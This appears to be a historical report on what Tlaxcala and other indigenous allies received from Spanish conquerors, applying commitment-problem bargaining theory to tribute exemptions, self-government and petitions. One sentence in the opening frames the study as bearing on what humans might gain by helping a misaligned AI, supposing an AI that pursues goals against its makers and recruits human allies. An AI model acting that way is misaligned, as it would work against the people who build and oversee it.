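# What Indigenous Allies Gained from Colonial Conquerors, and How Long It Lasted

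## Why conquerors needed allies and what allies could ask for

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, European conquerors relied on Mexican city-states, North American nations, Indian infantrymen and African kings to fight beside them, carry their supplies, interpret for them and govern on their behalf. In this report, an *ally* is an indigenous people, ruler or body of soldiers that fought or worked for a conqueror by agreement or for pay. Allies wanted something in return, and conquerors made them promises. Historians can trace, case by case, what the allies received, how long they kept it, and whether their usefulness ever stopped a conqueror from doing as he pleased. These cases also bear on what terms people could get for helping a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject.

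### Hundreds among tens of thousands

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire is the best-known case. Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 450 men, left a third of them on the Mexican coast and marched inland with the rest. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake. According to Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, more than 860 Spaniards died in the retreat and fewer than 500 escaped with Cortés, all of them wounded and without their cannon. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs and had sided with Cortés the year before. Ten months later he was back at the lake with three columns, each of about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies, or roughly 100 to 125 allies for every Spaniard.

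*Indian Conquistadors*, a collection of essays (Matthew and Oudijk 2007), includes a lower estimate by Oudijk and the historian Matthew Restall of some 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 allies. The journalist Stevenson gives 900 Spaniards, which may include the crews of the thirteen warships Cortés launched on the lake. Even the highest count of Spaniards and the lowest count of allies give more than 26 allies per Spaniard.

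None of these totals is firm. Spanish commanders often left their allies out of their reports. Pedro de Alvarado, who led the invasion of Guatemala, did not mention them in his first letter to Cortés from the campaign, and in his second he mentioned them in a parenthesis, as five or six thousand men alongside 250 Spaniards. Some accounts list captains instead of men, and since a captain's squadron held either 200 or 400 soldiers, a total can be wrong by a factor of two. Indigenous petitioners also had reason to inflate the numbers. But the disagreement is over whether allies outnumbered Spaniards by dozens to one or by a hundred to one, and Hassig and the Oudijk–Restall chapter both describe the Spaniards' position as "utter dependence".

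Disease and weapons also helped the conquerors. Restall lists epidemic disease and metal weapons beside the divisions among native states, and Hassig estimates that smallpox killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year of reaching the Valley of Mexico in October 1520. But weapons alone had not been enough before the epidemic. When Cortés first met Tlaxcala's army in September 1519, he lost more than 45 men and nearly all his food in weeks of fighting, and Hassig judges that attrition would soon have destroyed him if the Tlaxcaltecs had kept fighting.

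Tlaxcala had been losing its war with the Aztecs, and it stopped fighting the Spaniards because they could help. Central Mexican armies carried similar arms and struggled to break each other's lines. Spanish guns and crossbows could open a gap, but the Spaniards needed Tlaxcala's far larger force to exploit it.

This kind of dependence gives an ally *leverage*, the ability to obtain things because the conqueror would lose something without its help. How much leverage it has depends on each party's *outside option*, which is what that party can get if it refuses the deal, for instance by joining a rival power. In the summer of 1520 Cortés's outside option was very poor, since without Tlaxcala he had a few hundred wounded men and an enemy behind him. Tlaxcala's was poor as well, because refusing him meant facing the Aztecs alone. A conqueror's outside option improves when he can replace one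 ally with another, and Cortés found several, each of which made the others a little easier to do without. Warriors from the coastal town of Cempoala marched with him before Tlaxcala did, a claimant to the throne of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, joined him for the return to the lake, and the town of Xochimilco later claimed to have sent 12,000 men to the siege.

### Five kinds of gain and three tests

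Allies asked for five kinds of reward: honours, relief from taxes, self-government, land and pay. In Spanish America much of the evidence comes from the *probanza*, a sworn file of questions and witness answers that people used to prove their services and claim rewards. Spaniards sent in most of these files, asking for pensions, offices and *encomiendas* (grants of the tribute and labour of an indigenous community). Black soldiers who had fought in the conquest asked for pensions, house plots in the centre of colonial towns, and exemption from tribute, the tax that the Crown's subjects owed in goods, money or labour. From about 1550 indigenous nobles and town councils sent similar petitions, many of them addressed to the king.

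Honours are the cheapest reward a conqueror can give. Don Joachin de San Francisco, a lord of Tepexi in what is now the state of Puebla, testified that Cortés's side had given his grandfather a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and that his grandfather then conquered as many as twenty towns. Tax relief costs more because the ruler gives up revenue every year, and he can reconsider every year. Don Joachin was still asking for exemption from tribute in 1584, more than sixty years after his grandfather's campaign.

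Self-government meant that allies kept their own rulers, courts or councils, such as the *cabildo*, a Spanish-style town council. Land went to whole communities as well as to lords. Many of the Mexican warriors who invaded Guatemala with Alvarado settled there permanently, and their descendants were living near the Spanish capital in the 1560s. Pay mattered most in standing armies, above all to the sepoys, the British East India Company's Indian infantrymen, who served for wages and allowances.

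These gains differ in how easily a conqueror can take them back. He can stop wages at the next payday, and a new official can end tax relief by sending out collectors. To take back land, he has to evict the people living on it. A town that runs its own council has leaders who can write petitions, raise money and, if necessary, raise fighters. Land and self-government would therefore probably last longest, though this is only a guess to check against the cases.

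Three tests help to judge an ally's gain: whether the conqueror delivered it, how long it lasted, and whether it stopped him from doing something he wanted to do. The third is much the hardest to pass and to judge. A ruler may keep a promise for centuries because it suits him or does him no harm. A council of native nobles that collects the king's tribute, for example, is a real gain for the nobles, but it is also convenient for the king. To pass the third test, an ally has to show an occasion when the conqueror set out to do something, or plainly wished to, and gave it up because of what the ally might do. Many allies grew rich, or at least fared better than their neighbours, without any such occasion.

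### Why a promise loses its value after victory

The main obstacle for an ally is the *commitment problem*, in which a conqueror may have no reason to keep his promises once he no longer needs the ally. Political scientists developed this idea to explain war. Because fighting harms both sides, there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to a fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they so often fail to reach one. One of its explanations is that a settlement can leave both sides better off today and still collapse, because one of them will have a reason to break it later and no authority exists to stop it.

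He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face him in a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce. One of his historical examples is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. A war followed that both governments would have preferred to avoid.

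In Fearon's model, mistrust comes from the situation. The two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, but the deal fails because one of them has an incentive to renege. Even if Cortés was sincere, he would grow old, and the officials who took over from him would face the same temptation without having made any promise.

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much an ally can lose this way. A conqueror wants a prize worth 100 to him. He has a 10% chance of winning it alone and a 60% chance with the ally's help. His prospects are worth 10 without the ally and 60 with it, so beforehand the help is worth up to 50 to him. He has little to give in advance because the enemy still holds the prize, so he promises a share of it after victory. Since he will owe that share only if he wins, he could promise as much as 83 and still do no worse than he would alone (60% of the remaining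 17 is about 10).

After the victory, the conqueror reconsiders his promise. The ally has already given its help and cannot withdraw it. Breaking the promise would now lose him 5 through the risk of revolt and 3 through the trouble of replacing the ally's services. He is better off breaking any promise worth more than 8, so the ally can enforce only up to 8, even though its help was worth 50.

The conqueror loses from this too. Suppose the ally would lose men and harvests worth 20 in the campaign. A promise of anything between 34 and 83, if the conqueror kept it, would leave both of them better off than if the ally stayed at home. But an ally that sees ahead will believe none of those promises, so it stays at home and the conqueror fights with a 10% chance of winning. He would gladly bind himself to keep his promise if he knew how.

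Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule. Let B be the value of everything to be divided in the future, and let M be what the party whose power is growing will be able to secure by force once it has grown. That party can credibly promise the other side no more than B − M, because it will never later settle for less than M. In the example, B is 100 and M is 92, which leaves 8. If B − M plus whatever the growing party can hand over at once is less than the other side could secure by using its power today, the other side does better to fight now. Powell shows that bargains break down in this way when the balance of power shifts greatly and quickly. Conquest comes close to the extreme case, since the alliance is meant to cause the shift and the ally's own soldiers do much to bring it about.

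Many allies joined anyway, partly because they could not see the shift coming. The models assume that both sides do, but in 1519 nobody in Tlaxcala could have foreseen smallpox. Many allies also stood to gain from the enemy's defeat itself. If the enemy's fall is worth 50 to the ally in the example, raising the chance of it from 10% to 60% is worth 25, which covers the campaign's cost of 20 even if the conqueror promises nothing. Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that the conquest was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards turned to their own advantage. Such an ally gets part of its reward as soon as the enemy falls, and no later official can revoke that part. But it has little bargaining power, because a conqueror who knows that it will fight for its own reasons can offer very little in return for its help.

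### What can make a promise last

Three things can raise the largest promise the ally can enforce, which was 8 in the example. The first is that the conqueror may still need the ally. If he has another war coming and nobody else to fight it, replacing the ally might cost him 40 instead of 3, and the ally can then enforce a promise worth 45. Spanish captains kept recruiting thousands of Mexican warriors for two decades after Tenochtitlan fell. The East India Company needed its sepoys every year, and in 1857 they outnumbered its European troops several times over. This need lasts only until the wars end or the conqueror finds someone else to fight them.

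A third party may enforce the promise, as the sheriff would for the gunslingers. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which is useful only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. For indigenous allies in Spanish America, the obvious candidate was the king, who had courts and officials in the colonies and some interest in keeping his conquistadors in check. But he was also the main beneficiary of the conquest, so while an ally who appealed to him against a greedy settler might well get a hearing, an ally who complained about the king's own taxes was asking him to judge a case against himself.

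The ally may also be able to revolt, and the conqueror may believe that it would. Revolt takes men, weapons and leaders, and all three tend to dwindle after a conquest. Oudijk and Restall note that after 1521 the armies of Indian allies seldom numbered in the tens of thousands, because so many men had died in the war and the epidemics. The threat of revolt therefore shrank at about the time the conquerors were due to keep their promises. The kind of reward matters here. Fearon points out that a rising power may have good reason to give away some of its new strength, because doing so makes its restraint believable. A conqueror who leaves an ally its land, council and weapons does something like this, whether or not he means to, while one who rewards an ally only with titles gives it nothing it could later use against him.

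Broken promises do not always lead to open conflict. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's about two states bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so that each concession weakens the side that makes it. If strength shifts smoothly with territory, the two never fight. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the weaker state to accept. A conqueror can likewise erode its agreement with an ally gradually, replacing a full tax exemption with a reduced rate and later adding a surcharge, with no single step serious enough for the ally to rebel.

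## Tlaxcala's alliance and its first rewards, 1519–1545

Tlaxcala is usually described as a league of four small states, governed jointly by their hereditary lords and a large council. Díaz Serrano (2012), in *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España*, suspects that later Tlaxcaltecs made this arrangement look neater than it was, which is relevant to what Cortés promised them. By 1519 the league's long war with the Aztecs had become a siege. According to Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, the neighbouring city of Cholula went over to the Aztecs in 1517, and the blockade that followed cut off imports such as salt and starved many people. He takes these details from a single book whose methods he distrusts, though other historians mention the same war.

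### Enemy, then host

In August 1519 four envoys from Cempoala brought Tlaxcala's council an offer of friendship from Cortés. Two lords named Xicotencatl, father and son, wanted to attack the strangers, who might be working for the Aztecs. Maxixcatzin, another of the lords, wanted to accept. A third party proposed that the council welcome the envoys but attack the Spaniards anyway. If the attack failed, the council would accept the alliance and blame the fighting on someone else. The council agreed. The first battle took place on land belonging to the Otomí, a people controlled by one of Tlaxcala's four lords, which made the excuse easier.

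The Tlaxcalans nearly defeated Cortés in the September battles but did not drive him off, so the council turned to the other half of its plan and invited him in. Its envoys explained that they had taken him for a vassal of Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler.

The new allies understood their alliance differently. Cortés told his king, Charles V, that the Tlaxcaltecs had become "subjects and vassals". According to Guzmán Ortiz (2021), in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala*, her edition of a seventeenth-century petition, the Tlaxcaltecs accepted a king above their own lords but considered themselves free conquerors, equal to the Spaniards and permanently exempt from tribute. Neither side had much reason to argue over the difference while they still had a war to fight.

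The survivors of the flight from Tenochtitlan reached Tlaxcala in the summer of 1520. Cortés later wrote that he had feared the Tlaxcaltecs, seeing the Spaniards so broken, would want to finish them off. Instead the lords came out to meet them at the town of Hueyotlipan, and the Tlaxcaltecs fed them and treated their wounds.

Aztec envoys then offered the council a quarter of Aztec territory if Tlaxcala changed sides and destroyed the Spaniards. The younger Xicotencatl wanted to accept, but his father and Maxixcatzin argued against him and won. The evidence for who sent the envoys is thin. A petition that the cabildo compiled between 1680 and 1691 attributes the embassy to Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec ruler, but Guzmán Ortiz, who edited the petition, does not trace the episode to any of the thirteen earlier documents the cabildo used.

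If the Aztec offer was genuine, Tlaxcala's leverage was never greater, because refusing Cortés could now bring peace and a large gain in land. But the offer, like anything Cortés could offer, was only a promise, and nothing would have held the Aztecs to it once the Spaniards were dead. Whichever side the council helped would grow stronger and could more easily break its promises, and Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for generations.

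This position lasted about a year. In 1521 Cortés had the younger Xicotencatl executed for desertion. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier who wrote a memoir of the conquest, believed Xicotencatl was planning a rebellion, but the Tlaxcaltec chronicler Zapata thought Cortés had always meant to kill him and had waited until he could do it without immediate outrage in Tlaxcala. The alliance survived. After Tenochtitlan fell that August, as Ocon points out, Tlaxcala had no rival power left to turn to.

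### The promise of 1520

Tlaxcala later claimed that it had named its price while it could. In 1565 the cabildo drew up a questionnaire for Spanish veterans of the conquest, and in question 14 it asked them to confirm that Cortés had struck a bargain with its lords while he was recovering in Tlaxcala. They would supply men, arms and food for the war against Tenochtitlan. In the name of the emperor and the Crown of Castile, he promised them in return:

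- the city of Cholula and certain other towns
- a share of whatever he conquered
- custody of the fortress that the Spaniards were going to build in Mexico
- freedom from tribute for themselves and their descendants for ever, along with other liberties that the question did not specify.

The Spaniards could deliver the first three rewards only after a victory, which fits Cortés's position in 1520, when he had nothing to hand over. It is uncertain whether he actually promised them.

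The first difficulty is that none of the petitions Guzmán Ortiz traces invokes a pact with Cortés before 1562, fifteen years after his death. The cabildo had asked for freedom from tribute just the year before, but had then described the exemption as a privilege granted by Charles V. In the longer letter of 1562, which four Tlaxcaltec nobles presented in Madrid, the cabildo asked the king to honour the word that Cortés had given in his name. Díaz Serrano, quoted by Guzmán Ortiz, calls this an ingenious device, since Spanish society valued a man's word highly and the king above all had to keep his.

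The testimony of 1565 is weaker than it looks. Between July and October officials questioned seventeen veterans, eleven in Mexico City and six in Puebla, a Spanish town near Tlaxcala. All of them answered the same twenty-four questions, which set out the cabildo's version of events and asked whether the witness knew it to be true. One question referred to the "little resistance" that the Spaniards had met on first reaching Tlaxcala. The Spaniards had in fact fought for weeks, but only two of the seventeen said there had been resistance at the beginning, though some of the others may have arrived in Mexico too late to know. In a second inquiry, in 1576, the cabildo asked witnesses to confirm that there had been no fighting at all. Two of the eight contradicted it, and a royal judge who reviewed the file believed them. The king's decrees of 1585 nonetheless described a peaceful welcome.

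In *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, a lecture given in Mexico City in 1953, the historian Charles Gibson argued that Tlaxcala won its privileges by reshaping its own past and giving the king false information. Other communities did the same, and he regarded royal documents as the least trustworthy in the history of Spanish colonisation. He took the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted history of the conquest from 1552, as a sign that the Tlaxcaltecs had told the king nothing about the battles of 1519, but Guzmán Ortiz finds those battles in its third scene. Gibson's general warning still applies to question 14, because the people who wrote it wanted a tax exemption.

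The wording of the question also suggests that it was written later. It describes Cortés bargaining with the lords of Tlaxcala's four head-towns, whom the cabildo lists by name. Díaz Serrano finds that nobody named the four head-towns before 1540, and that earlier chroniclers disagreed about how many there were and who ruled them. One of the lords in the question, Tzihucoacatl, is missing from Ocon's list of the leaders who received Cortés in 1519.

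Still, Cortés had strong reason to make generous promises in 1520, and he was in the habit of making them. He publicly pledged lands and vassals to one Tlaxcaltec captain, Chichimecatecuhtli, for example. The clauses about Cholula and the fortress did not support a claim about tribute, so the cabildo had less reason to invent them in the 1560s. Cortés probably did promise the lords favours and a share of the spoils. The clause granting perpetual freedom from tribute is the hardest to believe on this evidence, since it was the one the cabildo most needed when it first wrote the story down.

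### What Tlaxcala received

Cortés did one thing for Tlaxcala while he governed Mexico. He kept it for the king when he was granting other indigenous communities to his followers in encomienda. In a letter of 15 October 1524 he told Charles V that he had done this not for the revenue but because the Tlaxcaltecs had played a large part in conquering the country, although he had first had to conquer them with great difficulty. He had not distributed them like the others, he wrote, "so that they may seem to have some more liberty". He did not mention an agreement, and the liberty he had in mind was partly a matter of appearances.

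Cortés's letter could not bind later officials, and Tlaxcala soon had to defend its position. Five of its nobles lived in Spain between 1527 and 1530 and took their case to the empress Isabella. The result was a royal letter of 1529, which Guzmán Ortiz counts as the province's first victory, a successful defence against encomienda. Díaz Serrano thinks the embassy won no definite grant, which is probably right. The empress praised the Tlaxcaltecs' services, but she also asked the Audiencia, the high court in Mexico City, who held them in encomienda and whether they should be freed. Five years after Cortés's letter, the royal court in Spain did not know whether the exemption was in force.

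The lords were also in danger at home. From 1527 the Franciscan friars in Tlaxcala turned from preaching to destroying temples and idols, and several native priests and nobles died in the campaign. Some of the dead had distinguished themselves beside the Spaniards at the fall of Tenochtitlan a few years earlier.

A second embassy did much better. Diego Maxixcatzin, whom the province had recently chosen as its first governor, sailed in 1534 with at least two companions and met Emperor Charles V. On 13 March 1535 Charles issued a *cédula*, a written royal order, declaring that Tlaxcala would always belong to the Crown, which ruled out encomienda. He also granted it a coat of arms and the title of loyal city.

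In 1537, according to Guzmán Ortiz, the lords joined the emperor's nobility as "cousins", a lower-tier rank that confirmed their lordship over their lands. The rank cannot have been worth much outside Tlaxcala, because in 1562 the province's rulers were petitioning for noble status again, hoping it would free them from tribute. In 1541 the Crown repeated its pledge never to give Tlaxcala away, after reading an account of the fathers and brothers the Tlaxcaltecs had lost in its wars. It renewed the 1535 privileges again in 1543.

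The cabildo developed alongside these grants and was working by 1537. In 1543 it agreed on a boundary with the council of Puebla, whose settlers wanted Tlaxcalan land. In 1545 the lords and a judge of the Audiencia, Gómez de Santillán, drew up the ordinances that gave the cabildo legal form. Some 220 electors chose a governor every two years. Each year they also chose four magistrates and twelve councillors, divided equally among the four head-towns. The four hereditary lords sat as permanent members. Most of the old ruling class could therefore keep governing under Spanish titles, but the cabildo could meet only when the Spanish governor of the province was present.

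### Going to the king

The Crown granted almost all of these privileges in response to requests, and a petition worked better when the petitioner delivered it in person. Guzmán Ortiz counts six embassies from Tlaxcala to Spain between 1527 and 1585. Díaz Serrano would reduce the count to five, because she finds that the mission historians had dated to around 1550 was a series of attempts, none of which brought a delegation before the king.

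In 1552 the viceroy, the king's deputy in Mexico, apparently refused to let Tlaxcalan nobles sail to Spain. The cabildo gave gold to a friar, Francisco de Molante, to cover the cost of obtaining a royal order. That summer it planned another embassy, which would carry a painted record of the wars, probably the *Lienzo*, and decided to pay for the journey with a special levy on everyone in the province. The embassy never left, but in August Prince Philip, the future Philip II, ordered the viceroy to give Tlaxcala's troubles his full attention. Díaz Serrano suspects that the gold given to the friar led to this order.

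The Crown also paid some of its petitioners' expenses. It reimbursed the Spaniard who looked after Maxixcatzin's party for their food, shirts and shoes, paid a Madrid merchant for their cloth and silk, and in 1541 gave another Tlaxcaltec 200 ducats to get home. Charles V had wanted young native nobles to come to Spain for an education, and he benefited when lords owed their standing directly to him instead of to a conquistador.

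For Tlaxcala, petitioning partly solved the commitment problem because it produced written promises. The ordinances of 1545 required the cabildo to keep its decrees and privileges in an archive with five keys, four for the lords and one for the Spanish governor. Whenever a new official arrived, the cabildo could show him what the king had signed. But the pact of 1520 was not in writing, and the 1565 questionnaire was an attempt to document it from the memories of old men.

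### Judging the early gains

The Crown delivered at least the main privileges it put in writing between 1535 and 1545. Tlaxcala stayed out of encomienda, bore its title and arms, and ran its own council. The terms of the alleged pact are much harder to find. The privileges that Guzmán Ortiz lists for these years do not include Cholula, the fortress or the share of conquests. The province was already paying tribute by 1522, which started a dispute that lasted for centuries.

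Tlaxcala's gains had lasted well by 1545, when its exemption from encomienda was twenty-one years old, counting from Cortés's letter. Tlaxcala went back for confirmation in 1541 and 1543, which suggests it did not think a single grant was safe, and later events proved it right. Gibson described the cabildo as vigorous around 1550 and able to protect the province against Spanish intruders, but broken by the end of the century. He thought that many of the privileges were only honorific, and that officials had ignored others from the start or soon after.

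It is more doubtful that Tlaxcala's leverage ever stopped a Spaniard from doing what he wanted. The best evidence that it did is the Crown's pledge of 1535 to keep Tlaxcala out of encomienda, which denied settlers the tribute and labour they wanted. The boundary of 1543, which the viceroy and the Audiencia supported, restrained the settlers of Puebla in the same way. But in both cases the king was restraining other Spaniards and gave up nothing himself. Tribute from a province under the Crown went to him rather than to a settler. In the passages that Guzmán Ortiz quotes from the grants of 1529 and 1541, the Crown gives past service as its reason and does not hint at what Tlaxcala might do if disappointed.

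When Spaniards wanted something from Tlaxcala that its lords would have resisted, the Spaniards went ahead anyway. Cortés executed the leader of the party that had opposed him, and the friars' campaign killed men who had been Cortés's allies.

The Crown's treatment of Moctezuma's heir also suggests that being feared brought little advantage. He came to Spain with four other nobles in late 1532 or early 1533 to claim his rights. The Audiencia thought their presence in Mexico was dangerous, so the Crown kept them in Spain until about 1540 and approved a post at court for the heir. Diego Maxixcatzin, whose province had not recently alarmed the Crown, arrived after him and was home with his decree within about a year.

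Gibson also compared Tlaxcala with Huejotzingo, Chalco and several other peoples that had joined the Spaniards in much the same way, and he thought they differed from it only in numbers. Tlaxcala stood out because it used its own history so successfully. On that view, it owed its early gains less to the 20,000 or more warriors whom Cortés could not do without in 1521 than to the delegations it later sent to a king who found its requests easy to grant.

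Even the cabildo, Tlaxcala's own council, served the king's interests. Spanish officials collected tribute elsewhere in Mexico, but from 1545 the cabildo was responsible for it in Tlaxcala. The nobles who had won self-government from the king therefore had to collect his 8,000 *fanegas* of maize (roughly 12,000 bushels) from their own people each year.

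## Tlaxcala's tribute exemption on paper and in practice, 1545–1821

Tlaxcala's best-known reward for helping Cortés is freedom from tribute, which Philip II granted in perpetuity in May 1585. But Gibson concluded that the exemption never took effect and that the province paid year after year from 1521, although many people believe the Tlaxcaltecs never paid tribute.

The main payment was 8,000 fanegas of maize, a total Spanish officials fixed for the province in 1530. The Tlaxcaltecs had to sow, harvest and deliver it whatever the market price. In 1550, according to minutes that Guzmán Ortiz quotes, the cabildo ruled that a commoner with maize should give half a fanega and one without should pay a *tomín*, an eighth of a peso. The minutes for 1548 record that the maize went to the people of Puebla.

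### Petitions for an exemption

The cabildo wrote to Philip II in 1561 and 1562 to ask for freedom from tribute. Also in 1562, a Spanish official examined how some of the province's governors and treasurers had handled its money over the previous five years. The cabildo objected that he should have gone back to the arrival of Cortés and counted the lords and commoners who had died in the war against the Aztecs, the metal and cloth that Tlaxcala had paid in tribute, and the men who had died fetching munitions from Veracruz, all without any pay from the king.

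Philip answered the letters in April 1563. He confirmed the province's government and boundaries, barred Spaniards from interfering in its trade, gave it the title "very noble and very loyal" and issued eight coats of arms. None of this lowered the tribute. Martínez Baracs (1998) points out in *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700* that the decree of 1535 had protected Tlaxcala's land as well as the province itself, and that Philip did not renew the protection of its land.

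Officials questioned Spanish veterans in 1565, and the cabildo waited ten years for an answer to their testimony. In the meantime officials raised the tribute assessment, and in 1567 the cabildo asked for at least a reduction. In 1569 Philip changed only the method of payment. The province could now farm a field in common and hand over 8,000 fanegas from the harvest, so that households would give labour instead of their own grain.

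In April 1575 Philip wrote to the viceroy and repeated as fact the claim that Cortés had promised the Tlaxcaltecs and their descendants perpetual freedom from all tribute. He then asked what privileges they already had. The cabildo replied with the inquiry of 1576. The judge who reviewed it advised Philip to refuse, because Tlaxcala was very fertile and populous. But he thought Philip should grant the Tlaxcaltecs many other favours, since they were loyal and warlike and prided themselves on being the Spaniards' friends.

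The judge accepted that Tlaxcala had earned a reward, but he wanted the king to grant it honours and keep the maize tribute. His use of the word "warlike" is a rare hint that Tlaxcala's strength, as well as its past service, still mattered to Spanish officials.

The next answer took nine years. Guzmán Ortiz describes two royal orders with almost the same text, dated 19 and 20 May 1585. In both, Philip listed Tlaxcala's services and the promise of Cortés, which by then included half of everything Cortés conquered. Philip ended the first order by asking for more information about those services, and the second by declaring the Tlaxcaltecs exempt from all tribute forever.

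It is odd that the king asked for more evidence one day and granted the request the next. The first order survives in manuscript in the Archive of the Indies in Seville, while Guzmán Ortiz takes the second from a nineteenth-century printed collection. Still, she accepts both, and Gibson also counted a tribute exemption among the province's privileges.

### A tax with a new name

By 1585 officials had been collecting Tlaxcala's maize for ten years as a *reconocimiento* ("recognition") rather than as tribute. As soon as Philip granted the exemption, his treasury officials ordered the province to keep paying the *reconocimiento*. The Tlaxcaltecs paid, and admitted that they were exempt only from any increase.

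The officials who chose the new word may not have intended this, since they were using it ten years before the exemption existed. The word was also useful to the cabildo. Tribute was the mark of a conquered people, and the new name let the Tlaxcaltecs keep their standing while the king still received his maize. In the 1640s the cabildo told the viceroy that Tlaxcala, unlike the other provinces, paid "by way of recognition", and in 1654 it explained that nobody had assessed its dues by the head because of the difference between conquerors and conquered.

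Smaller requests were more successful. In 1589, after an epidemic had killed thousands, the cabildo asked the viceroy to reduce the reconocimiento, and he agreed. In 1590 the king promised not to raise it for thirty years.

Three years later a new viceroy, Luis de Velasco, imposed a separate royal tax, the *servicio real*, also called the *tostón* after the four-real coin (half a peso) that each taxpayer owed. The cabildo agreed to pay it for two years, but officials went on demanding it in the third year and long afterwards. The Crown kept its promise in a narrow sense, because the reconocimiento stayed at 8,000 fanegas, but it collected another 8,000 pesos on top of that.

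Tlaxcala lost its exemption gradually, as in Fearon's later model. The province could and did challenge renamed payments and temporary taxes in court, and no single demand gave it much reason to rebel.

### Eight thousand fanegas among how many taxpayers?

Fixed totals became heavier as people died. According to Martínez Baracs, Tlaxcala had lost about 85% of its population by 1600. The treasury nevertheless calculated the tax of 1593 on 16,000 taxpayers and kept that figure for decades. In 1623 the indigenous governor, Gregorio Nacianceno, claimed that only 7,200 were left and asked for a new count. Officials finished it in 1628 and found 12,060, of whom 8,000 lived in indigenous towns and 4,060 worked for Spaniards. The share of each taxpayer depends on which number is right:

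| Taxpayers | Where the number comes from | Maize each (fanegas) | Tax of 1593 each (reales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | the treasury's basis in 1593 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 12,060 | the count finished in 1628 | 0.66 | 5.3 |
| 8,000 | those in the 1628 count living in indigenous towns | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7,200 | the cabildo's claim in 1623 | 1.11 | 8.9 |

The cabildo, which wanted a tax cut, gave the lowest figure in its petition of 1624, writing that 7,000 taxpayers remained of the 300,000 people who had lived in Tlaxcala at the conquest. The Crown's attorney refused any reduction in 1628 because informants had told him that the Tlaxcaltecs had hidden many taxpayers.

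But the cabildo's figure is not far from the 8,000 whom the officials found in the towns, and most of the gap between the two sides' figures is people living on Spanish estates and in Spanish workshops. Estate owners often failed to declare these workers, so the cabildo had to find their share elsewhere. It was still complaining about this in the 1680s. Compared with what the treasury had assumed in 1593, each taxpayer owed a third more if the cabildo could collect from everyone, and about twice as much if it could collect only from the towns.

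Self-government made the nobles on Tlaxcala's cabildo personally liable for shortfalls in the king's revenue. The province fell behind with the maize of 1597, and by 1608 officials had jailed more than 27 nobles or seized their property. Guzmán Ortiz writes that 27 were imprisoned, but Martínez Baracs's figure combines those jailed with those who lost property. To collect the unpaid tostón, officials auctioned the town's property and held the sixteen men then on the cabildo until they had recovered 21,599 pesos. Gibson notes that the indigenous government stopped working for many months.

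### What the nobles kept and the commoners paid

A generation earlier, the nobles had protected a substantial source of income. Many of them lived partly on rent from *terrazgueros*, the tenants who farmed their land. In 1563–64 a royal inspector, Jerónimo Valderrama, set out to end this arrangement in New Spain by making the tenants taxpayers of the king and giving them land of their own, so that they could stop paying their lords. The Tlaxcalan nobles who had been at court since 1562 negotiated an exception for their province. Lords elsewhere in the colony lost their tenants, and with them much of their power.

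With this exception the Crown gave up revenue of its own, which it had not done when it kept settlers from taking Tlaxcala in encomienda. The exception is therefore one of the stronger signs that the alliance could still restrain the king forty years after the conquest. But the accounts of the negotiation mention no threat of revolt, and the king could afford to leave one province's nobles their rents while he still collected its maize.

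The nobles' rents lasted longer than the promises about tribute. In 1571 Tlaxcalan nobles and their Otomí tenants at Huamantla, in the east of the province, agreed on how much the tenants owed. When some of the tenants rebelled, a viceroy enforced the agreement, but he forbade the nobles to sell the land or evict tenants who paid. In 1718, more than 150 years after Valderrama's reform, nobles from Ocotelulco, one of the four head-towns, were still relying on a royal order about tenants.

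Many noble families lost out all the same. They sold land to commoners and Spaniards, and Spaniards married into them and took over estates.

Commoners had to pay rent to some of these nobles and taxes to the cabildo the nobles controlled. Between 1640 and 1644 Topoyanco, Santa Cruz and three other towns sued the indigenous governor for overcharging. They claimed that full taxpayers were paying 5 pesos a year and those working for Spaniards 3½. With at least 12,000 taxpayers, that came to 54,000 pesos. The province's annual dues were only 19,450 pesos: 8,100 for the reconocimiento, 8,000 for the tax of 1593 and the rest for the Church and various officials. On these figures the average taxpayer paid 4½ pesos but owed about 1.6.

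The plaintiffs had a reason to exaggerate, and the Spanish governor, Diego de Villegas y Sandoval, ruled in favor of the cabildo. But he also reported that the cabildo had a surplus of more than 4,000 pesos in 1643, which it spent on the canopy for a viceroy's reception, and that he expected a surplus of over 5,000 in 1644. Even he therefore accepted that the cabildo was collecting at least a fifth more than it owed. Martínez Baracs regards his ruling as the product of a corrupt alliance between the two governments. The 5-peso figure also appears in 1670, when Spanish officials proposed replacing it with a lower rate.

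The nobles also petitioned for their own benefit. Between 1599 and 1606 the cabildo tried and failed to obtain a tribute exemption for the nobles alone.

Gregorio Nacianceno defended the province while pursuing his own fortune. In 1619 he argued that a councillor from Puebla should give up a ranch because the decree of 1535 protected all Tlaxcalan land, although Philip II had dropped that clause in 1563. In 1629 and 1630 he took possession, for the cabildo, of several ranches that a Spanish judge had abolished decades earlier. Meanwhile he acquired dozens of estates, houses and shops, and his enemies accused him of selling community land cheaply to Spaniards who rewarded him. Santa Cruz and a group of Spanish settlers jointly accused him of overcharging, and in 1636 officials removed him and seized everything he owned.

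Such alliances let the Crown bypass the cabildo. In the 1620s, Miguel Ruiz de Parada, a Spaniard who led the settlers hurt by Nacianceno's land policy, told commoners that they did not have to pay the king's taxes. Together they pushed for the new count of taxpayers that the cabildo had come to oppose.

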